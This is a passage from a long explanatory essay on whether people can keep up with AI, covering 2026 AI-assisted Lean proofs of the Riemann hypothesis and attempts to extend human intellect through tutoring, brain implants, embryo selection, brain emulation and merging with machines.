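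Naam correctly concludes that AI's real-world ability currently lags far behind its benchmark results. But the success rate of OpenAI's models on two- to four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so these results do not show that AI has reached a ceiling.

### Judging which research is worth doing

Machines have done worst on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Newsroom America describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, AI models designed new ways to evaluate AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR still saw some progress in designing evaluations, rating recent models "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

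Developers can't reward a model for choosing a good research topic as easily as for a correct proof, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good, and experts may disagree even then. Kapoor, who commented on METR's results, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

OpenAI has found a similar weakness in its own work. TechRadar reports that the company's systems still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that people have to correct. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on tasks without checkable answers to remain hard to establish. Nobody can yet tell whether machines face a ceiling here or are only improving more slowly.

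## Mathematics in 2026, when proofs came before understanding

In mathematics, unlike in choosing what to research, a program can check an answer that no person has read. People can therefore know that a result is true even if they cannot follow the machine's proof. In November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, in a form that nobody could read. This was the most direct test so far of whether machines can reach results that people cannot follow.

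### What Lean checks

Mathematicians write ordinary proofs to convince one another and leave out steps a reader can fill in, while a formal proof contains every step. To show that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician can write 2m + 2n = 2(m + n) and stop. In a formal proof, she also has to cite the definition of "even" and the rule for factoring out the 2, and someone must already have derived that rule from axioms.

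Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. The computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released it in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. Its users share a library of proved results called Mathlib, so nobody has to prove the same fact twice. A small part of the Lean program, the kernel, checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. The kernel checks every proof the same way, whether a person or a machine wrote it, so an AI model can make thousands of mistakes before it produces a proof that passes.

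The kernel establishes only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, and a person must check that this is the right statement. If someone defined a function badly, so that it had no zeros, "all its zeros lie on one line" would be true but worthless. An author could also slip in an unproved assumption or exploit a bug. In a discussion archived by the Lean community (2025), a user recalled that when someone proposed a blockchain system for verified Lean proofs, others immediately thought of ways to cheat it.

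*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed for any formal proof. Does the statement in Lean mean the same as the one mathematicians write in words? Does Lean run the code without errors? Is the theorem at the end really the one the author announced? And does the proof pass only because of a mistake in the kernel? None of these concerns whether the theorem is worth proving. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the Simons Foundation that Lean will certify even that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

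### The Riemann hypothesis and the August result

Prime numbers, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves, become rarer as numbers get larger. About 25 per cent of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8 per cent of those up to a million. Mathematicians have long had a good estimate of how many primes lie below any given number. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how much the true count can differ from that estimate.

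Riemann studied the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

This sum is finite when s is greater than 1, and Riemann extended the function to nearly all complex numbers. Leonhard Euler had already shown that the sum equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), for each prime p, so the function contains information about the primes. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many other points, which mathematicians call the nontrivial zeros. The hypothesis is that the nontrivial zeros all lie on the vertical line where the real part is ½.

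A zero with real part σ contributes an error to the estimate that grows like x to the power σ. When x is a trillion, x to the power ½ is a million and x to the power ¾ is a billion, so a zero well off the line would make the primes much less regular. Checking zeros one at a time could not settle the question, because there are infinitely many. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) notes that an online database contains more than 103 billion of them, all with real part ½.

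Mathematicians had therefore tried to prove that at least a certain share of the zeros lie on the line, and had reached 41.6 per cent. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of its model Claude had raised this to 67.2 per cent. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the whole hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. Sumner's messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going".

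Claude made its advance by combining two published lines of research, one going back to a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. Anthropic said it did not expect the technique to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. Even a proof covering 100 per cent of the zeros could leave infinitely many exceptions, just as there are infinitely many square numbers even though they make up a vanishing share of all whole numbers.

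Youness Lamzouri, a number theorist at the University of Lorraine, tried to read Claude's paper and gave up after two hours. He said there was something in it, but that it was too complicated and "not human", according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. In September he released a new proof that more than two thirds of the zeros are on the critical line. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites it, along with an October preprint by Knausgård that raises the share to 67.35 per cent. By the autumn, mathematicians were able to replace the argument that had looked inhuman in August and improve on it slightly.

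### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, 377 by Superinteressante's count and 706 by Understanding AI's. Most came from a single prompt, according to Torres. In May the company's models had resolved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, and in September they had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that Kontorovich said one of the October proofs would have won a human an instant Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. OpenAI later corrected or withdrew some of the papers.

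The release included a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. This is the claim that the real parts of the zeros never exceed some fixed number below 1. Mathematicians already knew that every zero has a real part below 1, but they could not rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1.

OpenAI's paper on it was 49 pages long. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University called the company's papers on the subject horribly written and said any journal would reject them immediately. Within a few weeks, Superinteressante reports, he said he had reduced the argument to half a page. A version for specialists can leave out a lot that a paper has to spell out, so the difference in length overstates how much simpler the argument became. Still, the argument evidently did not depend on most of the 49 pages.

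Roberts reports that mathematicians reacted with excitement and alarm. AI may help them make discoveries faster, but it could also undermine peer review, research culture and the value of graduate study.

### A proof in 17 million lines

In a four-page note posted on his website on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist employed by Anthropic, wrote that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to a family of related functions. They had worked on the proof for about six weeks. He released no paper, only 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who took the result as a warning about AI and said forecasters had expected a proof around 2035. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently suggested 2050.

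The proof derives from an argument by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov about a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, where a zero of multiplicity m counts m times. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a zero of multiplicity m at every point he wanted to count. If there are N such points, then N × m ≤ D, so N is at most D/m, and a higher multiplicity gives a tighter bound for the same degree. With a degree of 1,200 and a multiplicity of 10, for example, there can be at most 120 points.

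The obstacle is that whole numbers have no obvious multiplicity. Mathematicians find the multiplicity of a polynomial's zero by differentiating the polynomial, but they can't differentiate a number like 12. Alpöge had noticed how to imitate Stepanov's argument in a simple case, and he steered Claude towards a similar situation for the real problem. They tried to build up multiplicity there with theta lifts, a standard way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift would act like an additional multiplicity.

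Claude then proposed a chain of √X lifts for counting the primes up to X, which means a thousand lifts in a row for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and added in brackets, "And yet, what else could it be?" The idea astonished him, but it looked like the natural choice once he had seen it.

Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea of the proof as a conflict between how divisible certain objects are and how large they can be. Ordinary numbers behave similarly. A whole number divisible by 3¹⁰ is either zero or at least 3¹⁰ = 59,049 in size, so showing that its size is smaller than that proves it is zero.

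Alpöge was open about how little of the proof was his. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", that he had little mastery of one of the main subjects, and that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out might make no sense. But he had chosen the direction and guided Claude for weeks. In a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared him to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. The proof therefore shows what an expert and a machine can do together, while the October results are better evidence of what a machine can do with hardly any guidance.

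### How others checked it

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) points out that people announce proofs of the hypothesis every year and almost all are wrong. Experts usually need weeks or months to examine a serious attempt. This time, the two organisations that coordinate work on Lean and Mathlib announced the next day, 21 November, that they had "full confidence" in the proof.

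They first had to confirm that Alpöge had proved the right statement. More than a year earlier, David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had defined the zeta function for Mathlib and written a formal statement of the hypothesis, as they describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). They used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a classic result about primes, which would have been difficult if their definitions had been wrong. Alpöge could not have adjusted the statement to suit his proof, because it was already in Mathlib.

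The checkers then ran the proof through several kernels. Two, con-leche and con-ron, have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). To guard against malicious code, the checkers worked from an exported copy that could not run any of the original files. Andrew Sutherland of MIT separately compiled all 175,187 files. He found that the proof assumed only Lean's three standard axioms, as HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports. One kernel took about 28 minutes to accept the proof, and con-leche took about three.

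A physics student attracted a large audience by claiming to have found a fatal flaw in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but Singal, in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, reported in December that experts still found it sound. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not decided whether to pay. Its president said the prize rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026). The rules also require publication and a wait of at least two years.

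### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Many news reports said that the written proof was more than 250,000 pages long. Alpöge had given this figure in a footnote to his announcement, but Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that a few days later he explained it was a joke and apologised. He had been generating as much text as possible for fun, so the figure does not show how many pages the argument needs. The 17 million lines are real, but Alpöge admitted that they were "full of garbage" and expected much of it to be unnecessary.

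He was soon proved right. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter versions, as Techno-Science (2026) reports. They wrote one to be readable and the other to be as compact as possible, and both prove the same results as the original. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version the next day. If someone read one line every ten seconds and worked 2,000 hours a year, the three versions would take this long:

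| Version | Lines of Lean | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | 17.4 million | 24 years |
| Readable, 25 November | about 300,000 | 5 months |
| Compact, 25 November | about 76,000 | just over a month |

Within five days, the time needed to read the proof fell from most of a career to about a month. These estimates assume ten seconds per line and cover only reading, not understanding the argument. An expert can take much longer on a dense line of Lean.

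Others tried to turn the code into ordinary mathematics. Rubinstein wrote a guide with help from three AI systems. The version of 22 November has 265 pages and is unfinished, and a central step depends on 13 hypotheses that the guide does not prove. Two other written accounts have 1,687 and 1,155 pages, according to Root.cz, but AI did much of the work on them and no independent expert had fully reviewed them by the start of December.

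A University of Zagreb team led by Siniša Slijepčević found that the difficulty lay in the construction of the tower of theta lifts. srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* quotes him as saying that at least ten summaries appeared within a day of the announcement, but that they covered only 15 to 20 per cent of the proof. The rest was this construction, which he called a very deep "hole" and which seemed to contain the most valuable ideas. Several dozen AI agents spent four days working through it, while mathematicians sent them hundreds of prompts to keep them on track. The team also recognised results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, in some of the key steps, though neither name appeared in the code.

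Slijepčević said in early December that mathematicians already understood the key elements well. He thought a professional could now read and check the whole proof, but would probably need several years. In *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, Olga Holtz (2026) attempts a much shorter proof but leaves one necessary estimate unproved.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

For about a year and a half before Alpöge's announcement, an interviewer asked mathematicians how they would feel about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean accepted and nobody understood. A summary on HeadTopics gives their answers. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that, for him, 20 billion tokens of unreadable Lean would not count as a proof. De Moura thought that once several kernels had accepted such a proof, it would be a great achievement even if nobody understood it at first,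 and that researchers could then divide it up and study one piece at a time.

Ellenberg and de Moura could agree that the theorem is true and still disagree about how much has been achieved. Hundreds or thousands of papers assume the Riemann hypothesis, and their results became theorems as soon as it was proved, whether or not anyone understood the proof. But almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis. James Maynard of the University of Oxford, who won a Fields Medal for his work on primes, told The New York Times that mathematicians "really wanted to know why it was true". IBTimes Australia reports that he was excited to see the problem solved but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI.

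Tao thinks a person's proof usually comes with a "penumbra" of further insight. Someone who works on a problem for years learns why many approaches fail and which steps matter. A machine's proof can be correct without giving readers any of this. In a 2026 lecture, Tao divided mathematical work into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, letting other mathematicians digest it, and making it part of theory and teaching. He said that AI and Lean speed up the first two but cannot manage the other three alone. What happened in November partly supports him. AI also did most of the explaining, but people had to guide it and judge its explanations.

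Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended him, borrowing an image from Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto of a library that holds every possible book. On this view, Alpöge had found the right book but never pretended to be its author in the usual way. Calegari added that mathematicians could now start work on the hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times.

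Calegari's view is more persuasive. Other mathematicians could start shortening and explaining the proof only because Alpöge released it, and two weeks later they understood much more of it than he had. Conrad's objection would be stronger if such releases became routine, because whoever publishes a proof without an explanation gets the credit and leaves the slower work of explaining it to others.

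### The rival draft

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft that also aimed to prove a generalised Riemann hypothesis. Its author, Alessandro Masullo, had spent almost 12 years on it and planned to spend one more. Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, called it "all human, with no AI". Conrad, Masullo's former doctoral supervisor, had been reading the manuscript for months and described it as credible and without major gaps.

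If Masullo's argument works, people were capable of proving the Riemann hypothesis themselves, and AI did it a year or so before they would have. But nobody has shown that the argument works. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in it, found with the help of AI models. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* found a note on page 522 in which Masullo reminds himself to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. Masullo had not meant to publish the draft yet and said it was not ready to submit. An earlier attempt of his had failed.

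By early December nobody had reported a repaired version. The draft's failure would not show that people could never have proved the hypothesis, since most attempts at hard problems fail. Slijepčević says that several partial proofs, some very elegant, lack only one or two pieces. He hopes that mathematicians can complete one of them with an idea from the long proof.

### Too long, badly explained or beyond us

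Litt distinguished two reasons people might not understand a machine's proof. It might be badly explained, or so complex that nobody could read it in a lifetime. A third possibility is that a proof might depend on an idea people could not grasp, however well and briefly someone explained it. This possibility matters most for the question of human limits.

Much of the difficulty in 2026 came from bad explanation. Radziwiłł reduced 49 pages to half a page, which would have been impossible if the idea had been hard for an expert to hold in mind. Lamzouri gave up on Claude's August paper and then proved its main result another way. Sernau's team removed more than 99 per cent of the Riemann code without losing any of the main theorems. All three cases suggest that the machines' first drafts were bad, and machines can learn to write better ones. The physicist Adam Brown, interviewed before the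 proof, expects AI to become better than people at explaining mathematics as well as at finding it.

The Riemann proof's length was an obstacle for a single reader, but not for mathematicians as a group. The longest written account of it has 1,687 pages, about a tenth as many as the classification of finite simple groups, which people produced without AI by dividing up the work. Masullo's draft is not much shorter than the 500 to 1,000 pages that the Zagreb team estimated for some of the accounts now available.

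There is no good evidence so far that any part of the proof is beyond human understanding. It uses ideas that people developed, including most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to the mathematician Filippo Nuccio. Tao had said in March that a proof would need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields, and this one looks more like a connection. The boldest step anyone has described, the chain of √X lifts, made sense to Alpöge as soon as he saw it. But no single person had command of all the fields involved. Even Alpöge, who had prepared for this problem since he was a student, lacked one of the subjects it required. This is a limit of capacity, and Claude got past it by knowing more mathematics than any one person and working through the details far faster.

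However, this evidence is biased. Claude learned mathematics from human writing, so its proofs are likely to use human concepts. A system that learned mostly by searching for proofs and checking them in Lean, as AlphaZero learned chess from its own games, might develop concepts that are harder to translate. Some long proofs may also never become short. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 by having a computer check more than 1,800 configurations. Other mathematicians cut the number to 633 in the 1990s. People have known for 50 years that the theorem is true without an intuitive grasp of why, and as Tao points out, nobody has yet found a conceptually clear proof.

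Mathematicians could also fall behind even if they can understand every result. Superinteressante counted 377 results in the October release. If one mathematician took a month to digest each of them, the whole set would take more than 31 years. Many mathematicians can share that work, but the models that produced the results could produce another set long before they finish.

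## Attempts to raise human limits, 1960 to 2026

If machines produce results faster than people can absorb them, people could try to keep up by improving their tools, their training or their brains. The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted people and computers to work together as closely as a fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) called such a partnership symbiosis, because the tree needs the wasp to reproduce and the wasp needs the tree for food.

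In 1957 Licklider kept a record of his own working hours. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into comparable form, and then saw what they meant in a few seconds. If a machine had done all this preparation instantly, he could have worked almost seven times as fast (1/0.15). Any further gain would have required faster thinking. This is one man's record, and he hoped it wasn't typical.

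In his plan, people would choose the goals, suggest hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work. He contrasted this with "humanly extended machines", in which people do only the jobs that engineers have failed to automate. He expected machines to eventually outdo the brain at most kinds of thinking. Until then, he thought, people and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances, for a period that might last ten years or 500.

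The engineer Douglas Engelbart tested how much thinking depends on tools by tying a pencil to a brick. Writing became slower, larger and more tiring. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he suggested that a civilisation with only pencils like this would have kept fewer records and developed fewer long arguments. A better tool should have the opposite effect. He imagined a machine that let writers copy and rearrange passages quickly, so that they could follow more complicated trains of thought. In 1968 he demonstrated a computer with a mouse, on-screen editing and linked documents.

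Engelbart thought that tools for augmenting the intellect could produce greater intelligence in the whole system of a trained person, her language, her methods and her equipment. He did not claim that they raise a person's native intelligence. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963) defines his goal as helping people both understand and solve complex problems. A machine that returns a correct answer nobody understands would achieve only half of this goal.

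### Learning from AI and relying on it

AI can now do much of the work that filled Licklider's days, and it can teach. In a 2025 study at Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues gave 194 physics students one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor. Judging by a test straight afterwards, the students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, and they usually spent less time on the lesson. The researchers had given the tutor worked solutions and told it to reveal only one step at a time.

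In a trial published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that the design of an AI tool affected how well students later did without it. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics, some with AI and some without. Those who used an ordinary version of GPT-4 did 48 per cent better in practice than those without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken unaided. Those who used a version that gave hints instead of answers did 127 per cent better in practice, but only about as well as the students without AI in the exam.

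Adults can also learn less when they use AI. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported an experiment in which 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent in a quiz on the library, against 67 per cent for those without one. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations tended to do better than people who let the assistant write the code.

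Experienced people may also lose skills. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. When these doctors worked without it, they found growths in 22 per cent of patients, down from 28 per cent before they began using it. The study was not a randomised experiment, so other changes at the clinics could explain some of the fall.

These results suggest that people learn more from AI when they still have to do the thinking themselves. None of the studies tested whether AI can take people beyond what the best experts already know. The improvement among Go professionals after 2016 is better evidence that it can, though they still cannot beat the programs.

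### A faster connection to the brain

A brain-computer interface records signals from the brain and turns them into commands. When a paralysed woman tries to make a "p" sound, the part of her brain that controls her speech muscles still produces the signals for it. Electrodes pick up these signals, and software identifies the sounds she intended and assembles them into words. News India Times' *She lost her voice. A brain implant figures out what she wants* describes a device with more than 400 electrodes that sends data wirelessly from a unit in the chest, so no cable passes through the skin.

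These implants have changed some patients' lives. Casey Harrell, who has the muscle-wasting disease ALS, has communicated more than 1.9 million words through his in nearly two years, at about 56 words a minute. *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026) gives average speeds of 62 and 78 words a minute for two other systems. Typing by implant is slower. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a case of about 22 words a minute.

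If each character carries about one bit, 78 words a minute is about 6.5 bits per second. An expert typist reaches 10, so a healthy person would gain nothing from these implants as they are. Even a much faster implant might not help. A speech implant bypasses the muscles, but its user still has to decide what to say, and people seem to think at only about 10 bits per second.

Bostrom argued in 2014 that brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to produce superintelligence. *SRG 4*, an online reading group's guide to part of his book, lists his reasons: implants carry serious health risks, the eyes and ears are already hard to beat at getting information into the brain, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. Even if an implant delivered a textbook in one second, the user would still have to work through the ideas. Engineers also couldn't simply copy someone else's understanding into the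 user's brain, because each brain represents concepts in its own way.

An implant that enlarged working memory would be more useful. Someone who could hold ten items in mind instead of four might grasp relationships that other people can only work out on paper. Nobody has built such an implant, and engineers would probably first need to know far more about how the brain stores ideas.

### Choosing embryos

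Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and add up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to get a polygenic score, a rough prediction of a trait such as IQ. *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimated what parents could gain by implanting the embryo with the highest score.

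The average gain in IQ points is roughly

i(n) × 15 × √(v/2).

Here v is the share of the variation in people's IQs that the score predicts, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, a measure of how widely IQs are spread. Dividing v by two accounts for siblings differing less than strangers do. i(n) is how many standard deviations the best of n embryos lies above the average one. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred, so going from ten embryos to a hundred increases the gain by only about 60 per cent.

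Shulman and Bostrom's calculation gives a gain of 11.5 IQ points from selecting the best of ten embryos, which corresponds to a genetic predictor that explains 50 per cent of the variation in intelligence. Later estimates are lower. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the upper limit on the gain at about nine points, based on common genetic variants that explain 33 per cent of the variation. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses comparisons between siblings, which remove many of the effects of growing up in different families, and finds that a predictor could explain at most 14 per cent of the variation.

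| Basis of the estimate | Variation predicted (v) | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 50% | 11.5 points |
| Upper limit for common variants | 33% | 9 points |
| Upper limit from siblings | 14% | 6 points |
| Scores available when the sibling estimate appeared | 4.9% | 3.6 points |

Six points is less than the typical eight-point difference between two IQ tests taken by the same person a month apart. Most couples also have fewer than ten healthy embryos.

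Newer scores may do somewhat better. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tested one on more than 5,000 pairs of siblings and found an association of about 0.45 between the score and ability within families, after correcting for the unreliability of short IQ tests. Squaring this gives a v of about 20 per cent, or a gain of about seven points.

Polyakov (2026), in *Want a tall, smart child?*, is more sceptical and expects a gain of perhaps a few IQ points. Researchers derived the scores from people now in their fifties and sixties, and the same genes may affect children growing up today differently. Choosing an embryo for educational success might also raise the child's risk of bipolar disorder. At least two American companies already sell embryo tests for intelligence, according to Martschenko and Trejo (2026), in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos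 for desirable traits*. Britain, Germany and France ban the practice, but their bans have loopholes.

Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, and larger ones to build up over generations. Much larger gains would require scientists to make eggs and sperm from an embryo's stem cells. They could then combine these into new embryos, choose the best and repeat this many times without waiting for anyone to grow up. "SRG 4" mentions the possibility of a population whose average member is more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. Researchers have bred mice from eggs made from stem cells, but no human child has been born this way.

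Even then, a child conceived in 2026 is unlikely to do independent research before about 2050, while AI companies replace their best models within months. By METR's 2026 measurements, the length of tasks that AI can finish has recently been doubling about every four months. If that pace continued, those tasks would become more than four times as long in the nine months before the child was born.

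One member of the reading group pointed out that Good's argument about machines that design better machines also applies to people who design better people. But each round would take decades. Another member added that even a person of superhuman intelligence would lack the time and memory to become an expert in every field.

### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would avoid the wait by running a copy of an adult's brain on a computer. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs. A language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style well, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event the diary doesn't mention. An emulation would reproduce the processes in her brain, so it would either remember the event or know that it didn't.

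To map a brain's wiring, technicians preserve the brain after death, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. In September 2026 researchers released a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes it as the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, and says that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach".

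A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as the fly map. In 1986 researchers published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons, so the largest map has doubled in size about nine times in 40 years. At that pace, the 19 more doublings needed for a human brain would take until about 2110. Better AI could shorten this a lot, because people spend years correcting the software's mistakes. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for young zebrafish, but mapping a human brain at $100 per neuron would still cost $8.6 trillion.

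Researchers have mapped only small pieces of mammal brains at this level of detail. The largest human sample is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. People had fully checked only 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote.

A wiring map also leaves out much of what an emulation needs, such as how strong each connection is and how chemicals change the brain's behaviour. Researchers could learn some of this by recording neurons in a living brain, but they have never recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The startup Eon Systems says it has connected an emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body and hopes to emulate a mouse within two years. But The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the brain model was based on work published in 2024, and that Eon had not released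 the link to the body, which was the new part.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse neuron needs 300,000 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed no more, a few hundred modern chips could do the arithmetic for a whole brain. Storing the model would take 4,500 to 9,000 chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each, which is fewer than large data centres already have.

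A working emulation would at first think no better than the person it copied, though engineers could run it faster and make more copies. It would not help the original person, who would have died before the brain was sliced. Philosophers disagree about whether the copy would be the same person. If mapping a brain is affordable only with advanced AI, emulation will arrive after the AI it was supposed to help people keep up with.

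### Merging with AI

Some people hope to keep up with AI by merging with it. At a Chinese science-fiction conference in March 2026, the investor Mi Lei predicted that humans and machines would evolve into a combined form of life. *现实的引力与想象的边界* (米, 刘 and colleagues, 2026), an edited record of the discussion, includes Liu Cixin's objection that adding a small human part would mean little once machines were far ahead.

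Crude estimates of computing power support Liu. A data centre with a million chips performs about as many operations as 100,000 brains, so a person who merged with it would contribute about 0.001 per cent of the total. Her contribution could still be important, just as a driver decides where a car goes while supplying almost none of its power.

Comparing the human-AI pair with the AI alone is more informative. Suppose an AI solves 90 problems out of 100 and a person solves 40. If the pair solves 97, the person has contributed something the AI lacked. If the AI can already solve all 40 of her problems and she can't tell when it is wrong, she adds nothing, and she lowers the score whenever she overrules a correct answer. The human contribution has shrunk almost to nothing in chess, but in mathematics Alpöge's choice of direction still seems to have mattered in 2026.

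The reading group had a similar argument about Bostrom's book. One member thought that the intelligence of a team of people and ever better AI would have no upper limit. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The first agreed, but said that people would still supply the initiative and make up for the AI's weaknesses. This is close to Licklider's division of labour, though he expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years" and made no promise about later years.

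Setting goals gives a person power, but it doesn't make her think better. A patient who asks a surgeon to remove a tumour gets what she wants without learning any surgery. Similarly, someone who asks an AI to cure a disease may get a cure and understand no more biology. She is better off, but she hasn't gained comprehension in Engelbart's sense.

Defenders of merging reply that tools have always become part of human thought. The astrophysicist Zhang Shuangnan told the conference that machines make up for people's lack of strength, vehicles for their lack of speed, and AI now for their limited memory and intelligence. He uses AI every day and thinks he is evolving with it. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto's notebook can be part of his memory because he always has it and trusts it. By the same reasoning, an AI that someone always has and trusts could be part of her mind.

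The comparison works best when the AI stores or retrieves things that the person already understands. Otto wrote the entries in his notebook himself, and Clark and Chalmers listed his earlier acceptance of them as one reason to count them as his beliefs, though they weren't sure it was essential. When an AI has just discovered a theory, the person has not yet considered or accepted it. She can study the theory and come to accept it, but her brain's limits still apply to that study.

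Zhou Hongyi, who founded the Chinese software company 360, gave Zhang a different answer. Earlier tools needed people to use them, he said, but AI agents can replace those people. Zhou had been trying to program with several agents at once. They wrote good code faster than he could read it, and he found he lacked the brainpower to manage them all. He expects people to hand over writing code first, then checking and maintaining it, until they can no longer program on their own.

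Programmers would then depend on machines that did not need them, so the relationship would no longer be a symbiosis as Licklider defined it. Zhang, though optimistic, had a related worry about where the next generation of experts would come from, because expert programmers and scientists used to learn by doing the simple work that AI now does.

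## Liu Cixin and other writers on being surpassed, 1964 to 2026

Decades before programmers began to rely on minds they cannot follow, science-fiction writers were describing people who did. Nobody can write down the thoughts of a mind much cleverer than her own. The Chinese novelist Baoshu, quoted in a Berggruen Institute report, finds it hard to imagine something so far above human thought that it almost resembles a god. Writers therefore usually show what such a mind does to the people near it. Their stories are poor evidence about superior minds, but writers can use them to explore how people might live beside one.

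Ken Liu, an American writer who translated two volumes of Liu Cixin's best-known trilogy, argues in ChinaTalk's *Ken Liu on AI and Freedom* that science fiction is mythology, not prophecy. He thinks George Orwell's and Mary Shelley's books last because they supply metaphors people can think with. Some stories also contain arguments, which readers can check like any others.

### A machine that lectures its makers

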